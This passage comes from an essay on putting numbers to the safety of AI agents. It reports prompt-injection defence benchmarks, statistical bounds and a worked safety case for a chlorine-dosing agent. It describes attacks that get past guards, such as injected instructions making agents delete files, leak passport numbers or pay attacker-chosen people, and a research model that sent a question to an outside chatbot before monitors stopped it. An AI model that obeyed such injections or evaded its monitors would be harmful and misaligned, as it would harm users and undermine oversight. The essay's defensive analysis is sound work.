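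Yu and colleagues' guard cut attack success in the banking suite from 46.5 percent to zero. The agents made the call the attacker wanted in 240 of 572 episodes across two models and two kinds of attack, and the guard blocked it every time.

### What the guards cost

The cost in ordinary tasks varies widely. The tests below used different models, so only the two figures within a row are comparable:

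| System and AgentDojo suite | Tasks completed without the rules | Tasks completed with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, banking | 79% | 71% |
| Yu and colleagues, travel | 75% | 70% |
| Yu and colleagues, office work | 88% | 65% |
| Yu and colleagues, Slack | 91% | 14% |
| ELBA, Slack, four models | 67–86% | 38–48% |
| CaMeL, Slack, four models | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| PACE, AgentDojo overall, three models | 63–76% | 60–75% |

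Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all of the loss of usefulness under their guard to tasks in which the agent must act on something it has read. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill when the account number appears only in the bill itself. The guard cannot distinguish that number from one an attacker planted, so it rejects both.

The dosing agent should lose less, because engineers can list every setting it may propose. Aljumaily and colleagues also expect deterministic rules to work best for machine settings, but have not tested this on a working plant.

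A guard can also reach zero successful attacks by refusing nearly all requests. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a program that blocks privileged requests based on their source, before the model receives them. None of 750 attacks succeeded, compared with 18.5 percent without a defence. But the program also blocked every harmless privileged request from a user or a tool.

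A guard with more information can avoid blocking some legitimate actions. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, a fixed allow-list blocked all 30 major changes that managers had approved. A guard that compared each call with the approval records let all 30 through and still admitted no unauthorised calls.

### How much a zero is worth

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. ELBA resisted all 735 attacks, so its upper bound is about 0.4 percent. That bound is four times the highest failure probability allowed in SIL 3. IEC 61508 lists 46,000 failure-free demands for SIL 3, more than 60 times as many as ELBA faced. If an attacker made all 87,600 of the dosing agent's yearly proposals hostile, a failure rate of 0.4 percent would mean about 350 overdoses a year.

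Even the 0.4 percent assumes that the trials were independent, but the 735 runs repeat 105 pairs seven times each. Leong shows how much this can matter. In another test, a program removed unsigned text before the models could read it, and none of 10,245 responses carried out the attack. Treated as independent, those responses would give a bound of 0.03 percent. They came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, so Leong gives a bound of 4 percent. The same correction changes the other zeros:

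| Test | Attacks, none successful | Bound if all are independent | Distinct cases | Bound from distinct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA, each model | 735 | 0.4% | 105 pairs of task and goal | 2.8% |
| Leong, blocking by source | 750 | 0.4% | 15 pairs of model and attack family | 18% |
| Leong, removing unsigned text | 10,245 | 0.03% | 74 pairs of model and scenario | 4.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking, one model | 288 | 1.0% | 144 pairs of task and goal | 2.1% |
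| PACE, adaptive attacks | 30 | 9.5% | 30 pairs of task and goal | 9.5% |

The distinct cases are not fully independent either. ELBA's 105 pairs contain only five attacker goals, and five clean trials would give a bound of 45 percent.

All these bounds also hold only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, but a real attacker will look for one that the testers left out.

### What a proof adds

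Zhou and colleagues write that ELBA's security with policies on is "not a statistical quantity". They prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds when an agent writes part of the program, as long as ELBA checks that part before running it. The proof holds for any program the model produces, so it covers a model under an attacker's control, and running the same attacks an eighth time would add almost nothing to it.

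A count of resisted attacks bounds the probability that the guard fails on an attack like those tested, while a proof lowers the probability of imperfection, which is still meaningful when an attacker chooses the inputs. The 735 runs are still useful for testing the proof's assumptions, including that the code connecting ELBA to the tools is correct.

A proof also has to apply to the program that runs. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a version of PACE that carries out only what its checks approved, but all their experiments used a version that can restore a call one of the checks blocked. The 30 resisted attacks therefore do not test the version that the proofs cover. Li and colleagues also tested CaMeL, whose design comes with a security proof. With two of their three models, 28 and 36 percent of attacks in the worst group succeeded against it. Those attacks may have been outside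 CaMeL's policies, or the test set-up may have differed from the design.

The rule itself may also be wrong, even if a guard can be proved to enforce it perfectly. Leong compared two checks meant to keep an agent from deleting files outside one folder. The simpler one, which could have been proved correct in this sense, checked only whether the path as written began with that folder's name. It allowed all 34 attempts that used a symbolic link, a file inside the folder that points somewhere outside it. The other check followed the link first and refused all 34.

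Testing can find such mistakes if the tester chooses cases to expose them. Leong's guard was supposed to reject old records, but it accepted one dated ten minutes in the future because it calculated a negative age. One test with a future date revealed the flaw, which no number of tests with ordinary dates would have found.

### The attacks that still succeed

Nearly all of the described attacks that got past a strict guard did harm within the rules. Aljumaily and colleagues' guard allowed a false report because the agent had permission to write reports. In 31 of 42 trials in Leong's tests, a hostile instruction led the agent to delete files in a folder where it had permission to do so. Yu and colleagues' guard allowed one model to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. Five attacks on their other model succeeded in the travel suite. Four of these only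 aimed to make the agent recommend a hotel, so there was no action for the guard to check. In the fifth, however, the guard allowed a false calendar entry because its rule was weaker than the written policy.

How often these attacks succeed depends on the model. Yu and colleagues' banking tests recorded no successful attacks, but injected instructions still led one model to pay people already in the account's history in 8 of 288 episodes, and the other model to do so in 11 of 140. The second model's payments totaled $41,250. An operator who changes the model should therefore measure this rate again, even if the guard stays the same.

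The measured rate also depends on whether the tester includes attacks that obey the rules. Against the dosing guard with its original three checks, attacks that send prohibited settings would never succeed, but attacks that make the agent keep the pump at 30 litres an hour while the flow halves would always succeed.

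## Assembling the claim and keeping it valid

An operator who wants a regulator to accept a figure for the dosing pump needs an argument as well as test results. Safety-critical industries often use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A safety case starts from a top claim, splits it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each. It also states its assumptions, so that a reader can see what would invalidate the argument.

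The top claim for the pump is that there will be at most 0.001 overdoses a year. Each smaller claim sets a limit for one route to an overdose, and these limits must add up to no more than 0.001.

### The pump's safety case in one table

The earlier division of the target left nothing for false blocks or for an agent that bypasses the guard. In the table, 0.0001 of the guard's share now covers false blocks, and the design must exclude bypassing altogether. The guard's remaining 0.0003 is split between design flaws and worn parts. The first design is the guard with its original three checks, tested once a year, and one good flow meter. All rates are in overdoses per year.

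| Route | Allotted | First design | After redesign | Evidence for the redesign | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the guard | 0.0002 | 0.0088 | 0.000003 | Exhaustive test, then 1,000 random harmful proposals | A change to the guard or to the mix of harmful proposals |
| Worn part in the guard | 0.0001 | 0.1 | Below 0.00000001 | Failure records and a self-test before every proposal | Faults that the self-test misses |
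| Cause shared by model and guard | 0.0003 | 0.001 or more | 0.0003 | Meter records and judgement | More shared faults than assumed |
| Harm within the rules | 0.0003 | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 10,000 simulated years | Conditions missing from the simulator |
| False block | 0.0001 | 0.0009 or more | 0.0000003 | A million harmless simulated proposals | A new limit on reductions |
| Bypassing the guard | None | Unknown | Excluded | Inspection of connections and passwords | A new connection or a borrowed password |

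The first design exceeds every allotment. It totals about one overdose a year, a thousand times the target, and nearly nine-tenths of that harm comes from actions the rules allow.

Fixing that line requires a guard that uses the flow reading and can turn the pump down itself, because blocking a proposal leaves the pump at its current setting. Every second, the redesigned guard calculates the highest setting that keeps the dose at or below 3.6 milligrams per litre, and lowers the pump if it is above that. At a flow of 150 cubic metres an hour, that limit is 21.6 litres an hour. The gap between 3.6 and the legal limit of 4 allows for a flow reading that is 10 percent too high.

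Engineers can test this rule without the language model by having a simulator always propose the highest setting the guard will pass, through 10,000 years of simulated flow. If no overdose occurs, the 95 percent upper bound on the overdose rate is 3/10,000, or 0.0003 a year, counting a day of illegal water as one overdose. At 1,000 proposals a second, the run takes ten days on one computer. This bound is probably the least secure figure in the table, because a plant with 50 years of flow records has to build the 10,000 simulated years from the same few storms.

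False blocks caused overdoses when the step limit stopped the agent from cutting the chlorine dose quickly, so the redesigned guard applies that limit only to increases. A flaw could still make the guard wrongly block a reduction, but it wrongly blocked none of a million harmless simulated proposals, which makes that chance negligible. However, the agent can now turn the chlorine off in one step, so the operator needs a second safety case, with its own target, for underdosing.

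If a worn relay sticks, it stays stuck for an average of six months before the yearly test finds it, and lets through about four harmful proposals in that time. If the relay sticks once in 42 years, the failure rate of the device in Brissaud and Oliveira's example, this causes 0.1 overdoses a year. The redesigned guard tests itself one second before each proposal by checking that it blocks a prohibited setting. The test has to cover the whole path to the pump, because if 5 percent of these faults escaped it and stayed hidden until the yearly test, they would cause about 0.005 overdoses a year, five times the target.

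The remaining lines need less work:

- The new rule needs a new exhaustive test. If the flow reading has 500 possible values, the guard's 321,602 cases become about 161 million, which takes a computer two days.
- A second flow meter on a different physical principle brings meter faults down to 0.0001, which leaves a reserve of 0.0002 for shared causes that nobody has measured.
- The agent's computer gets one connection, to the guard.

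The redesigned total is about 0.0006 overdoses a year. An assessor could still reject this figure by applying a claim limit of 0.0001 to the guard and its shared causes, because that limit alone implies 0.00088 overdoses a year.

### The two claims

For ordinary operation, the operator can now write:

> With 95 percent confidence, this version of the agent and guard causes at most 0.001 overdoses a year at this plant. This holds while the flows, the solution and the mix of proposals stay as stated, nobody attacks the system, and the agent has no other route to the pump.

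The gap between 0.0006 and 0.001 leaves room for sampling error. Harm within the rules could occur at twice its allotted rate without exceeding the target, and 10,000 clean simulated years rule out a rate that high with 99.75 percent confidence. The 30,000 clean proposals likewise rule out twice the assumed rate of harmful proposals with 99.75 percent confidence. Sampling error therefore accounts for only half a percentage point of the 5 percent doubt, leaving 4.5 points for doubt about the assumptions.

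That remainder is a judgement, and the 0.001 is not an average. A 4.5 percent chance that the assumptions are so wrong that the plant does no better than the first design would mean an average of 0.045 overdoses a year, 45 times the target.

The claim about an attacker is:

> Suppose an attacker can make the model propose anything, at any time, but cannot change the guard, falsify its readings or reach the pump by another route. Then, if the solution has its stated strength, the chance of any overdose in 20 years is at most 3 percent.

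Of that 3 percent, 0.1 points come from a possible flaw in the guard, 0.1 from a part that fails in the second between the self-test and the proposal, and 0.6 from rules that turn out too loose. The flow meters contribute the most, 2 points. In ordinary use, only one misreading in ten leads to an overdose, but a fully hostile model that holds the pump at the highest permitted setting makes every misreading lead to one. The operator could cut the meters' contribution to 0.2 points by adding a chlorine analyser that closes the outlet valve, even if the analyser fails one time in ten.

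The earlier version of this claim left out false blocks and harm within the rules. This version covers more because the new guard limits the dose itself. It still doesn't cover an attacker who stops the chlorine.

### What makes the evidence expire

A new model version or prompt invalidates the count used to estimate one harmful proposal in 10,000, along with every line that depends on that estimate, including those for flaws and worn parts in the guard. A new tool may give the agent a way to bypass the guard. A new rule invalidates the exhaustive test and the simulated years. If the mix of inputs changes, because of wetter winters or a new supplier, every figure based on the operating profile needs to be rechecked.

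AI developers have the same problem. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which assessed the model Claude Opus 4, stated the conditions under which its conclusions would cover a later model. The company judged that Opus 4.1 met them and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. A water company could also write the expiry conditions in advance. It should be more cautious about applying one model's error rate to another, since two models with similar abilities may still differ tenfold in how often they make a rare mistake.

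If the supplier updates the model every month, no version lasts long enough to complete the 3,000 hours of clean operation, or about four months, that the original plan needed. Each update resets the count, and one clean month gives 7,300 proposals, which is only enough to show that at most one in 2,400 is harmful.

One solution is to test each version offline. If a simulated proposal takes five seconds, 1,000 copies of the model can generate 30,000 in two and a half minutes, so the difficulty is making the simulations realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examines how well simulated use forecasts the rate at which a new model will misbehave after release. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and also examines whether such simulations are harder for a model to recognise as tests than handmade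 ones. The study excluded conversations with attached files and those from users who had not allowed this use of their data, so its estimates best describe the remaining traffic.

The pump's operator could feed last year's sensor logs to each new version in the same way. But once the new version picks a different setting from the old one, the recorded readings no longer match what the pump would be doing, and a simulator has to supply the remaining readings. The researchers treat agents whose tools depend on the outside world as an especially hard case for the same reason.

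The assessor can instead stop relying on the model and assume that every proposal is harmful. To stay within its allotment, the guard then needs to pass about 162,000 random tests instead of 1,000, which takes a few minutes. Worn parts cause 0.00007 overdoses a year. Overdoses from meter faults rise to 0.001 a year, so the plant needs the chlorine analyser to bring them back to 0.0001. With the reserve for other shared causes and the allotment for harm within the rules, the total is about 0.0009, still within the target. The supplier can then update the model as often as it likes. The random tests should still resemble the harmful proposals that future models will make, but nobody can check this in advance, so the claim depends more on the exhaustive test.

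This option seems better for the pump. The operator can choose it only because the guard can calculate the harm from a few readings.

### Updating the claim while the plant runs

If an operator watches the results come in and stops when they look good, a 95 percent bound can be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful proposals falls below one in 10,000 after 30,000 proposals if none is harmful, after 47,000 if one is, after 63,000 if two are, and so on. A model whose true rate is exactly one in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing at the first of these points. If the operator would accept it at any of the first five, its chance of passing is about 12 percent.

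A confidence sequence is a bound that stays valid however often someone inspects the data. Suppose a gambler starts with one pound and bets against the true rate being p, at odds that are fair if the rate is p. If the rate is p, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. The 95 percent bound keeps every value of p against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 pounds.

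Suppose the gambler puts half the pound on there never being a harmful proposal, and spreads the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After n clean proposals the gambler has about

½ ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ pounds,

which reaches 20 when p is about 3.7/n. The operator therefore needs 37,000 clean proposals instead of 30,000, a small price for being able to look every day. After one harmful proposal the price is much higher, about 188,000 proposals instead of 47,000, though a gambler who concentrated on low rates would do better. All this assumes independent proposals and a steady rate, as the simpler bound does.

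An assessor with prior beliefs can update them instead. Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case probability that a run of future demands will succeed, which rises with each success and falls with each failure. The worst prior depends on the claim, so an assessor cannot reuse the one for "no failures next year" to support "a failure rate below one in 10,000". They also give a version that tolerates a fixed number of future failures, which would suit harmful proposals that the guard blocks, but not overdoses.

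The guard's log of blocked proposals gives early warning that the model has changed. At the assumed rate, the model makes 0.73 harmful proposals a month. Four or more in one month would happen by chance about once in 12 years, so four is a sensible threshold for investigating. Harm from actions the rules allow never appears in the log, so the operator has to look for it in the chlorine readings.

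Conditions can also drift without any change to the software. Suppose one proposal in 200 is harmful during storms and one in 20,000 at other times. If storms account for 1 percent of proposals, the overall rate is about one in 10,000. If they account for 4 percent, it is about one in 4,000. A contract between the operator and the regulator could include both rates, specify when each applies, and require a person to set the pump if storms account for more than 4 percent of proposals.

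Bensalem and colleagues propose something similar for agents in general. As conditions worsen, their system permits the agent fewer actions and tools or requires a check after fewer steps. But they list the gradual weakening of a probabilistic guarantee under drift as an open problem. The pump's version works in theory because the drift is a single number that the operator can measure, but that number would not reflect an unfamiliar kind of storm.

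### What AI developers publish

The largest developers now discuss safety cases for their own models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of the company's most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

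OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm.

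The safety figures in that account are response times. On 20 September, a model in training got a question out to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is useful, but most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the job. An assessor would also want to know how often the monitors miss such events.

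Anthropic's approach looks more like the pump's table. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds an argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from eight numbered claims. The report breaks expected harm into terms that are multiplied and added, but its grades are words such as "unlikely" and "low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and training. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

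*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated this kind of argument, suggesting that developers could at first argue from lack of capability but would later need to argue from safeguards. An argument from lack of capability stops being valid when a stronger model arrives, and the tests that support it are becoming less informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work by February 2026. The company then based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

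Some developers commit to estimating probabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm in three areas of risk. It is harder to say whether regulators should require such estimates.

The case for requiring them is that words don't show how much a risk has changed. Anthropic's grade for misalignment risk went from "very low" to "low" in August, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, and a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Nobody can add up the "low" risks of five developers, or compare them with what the public would tolerate. ai.rud.is also reports that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters for chemical and biological requests. A developer with a numerical claim would have to work out how much that gap added to the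 risk, as the pump's operator did for a relay stuck for six months.

The case against is that most of these numbers would be guesses. The pump has one narrow harm, a few hundred possible settings and a formula that connects them. A model that writes code and reads a company's messages has no such narrow scope or formula, and there is no frequency data for the largest uncertainties, such as whether it is hiding abilities from its testers. A figure such as one in 10,000 would look like a measurement, much as a safety integrity level does. A legal threshold would also give developers a reason to adjust their guesses until they met it.

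The objection is much stronger against a single overall probability of catastrophe than against numbers for things developers can count. If an outside assessor planted 300 varied violations and the monitors caught them all, the 95 percent upper bound on their miss rate for violations of that kind would be 1 percent. A regulator could require that figure, the time from alert to shutdown, and a list of changes that would void both. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, so outsiders are already in a position to run such a test.
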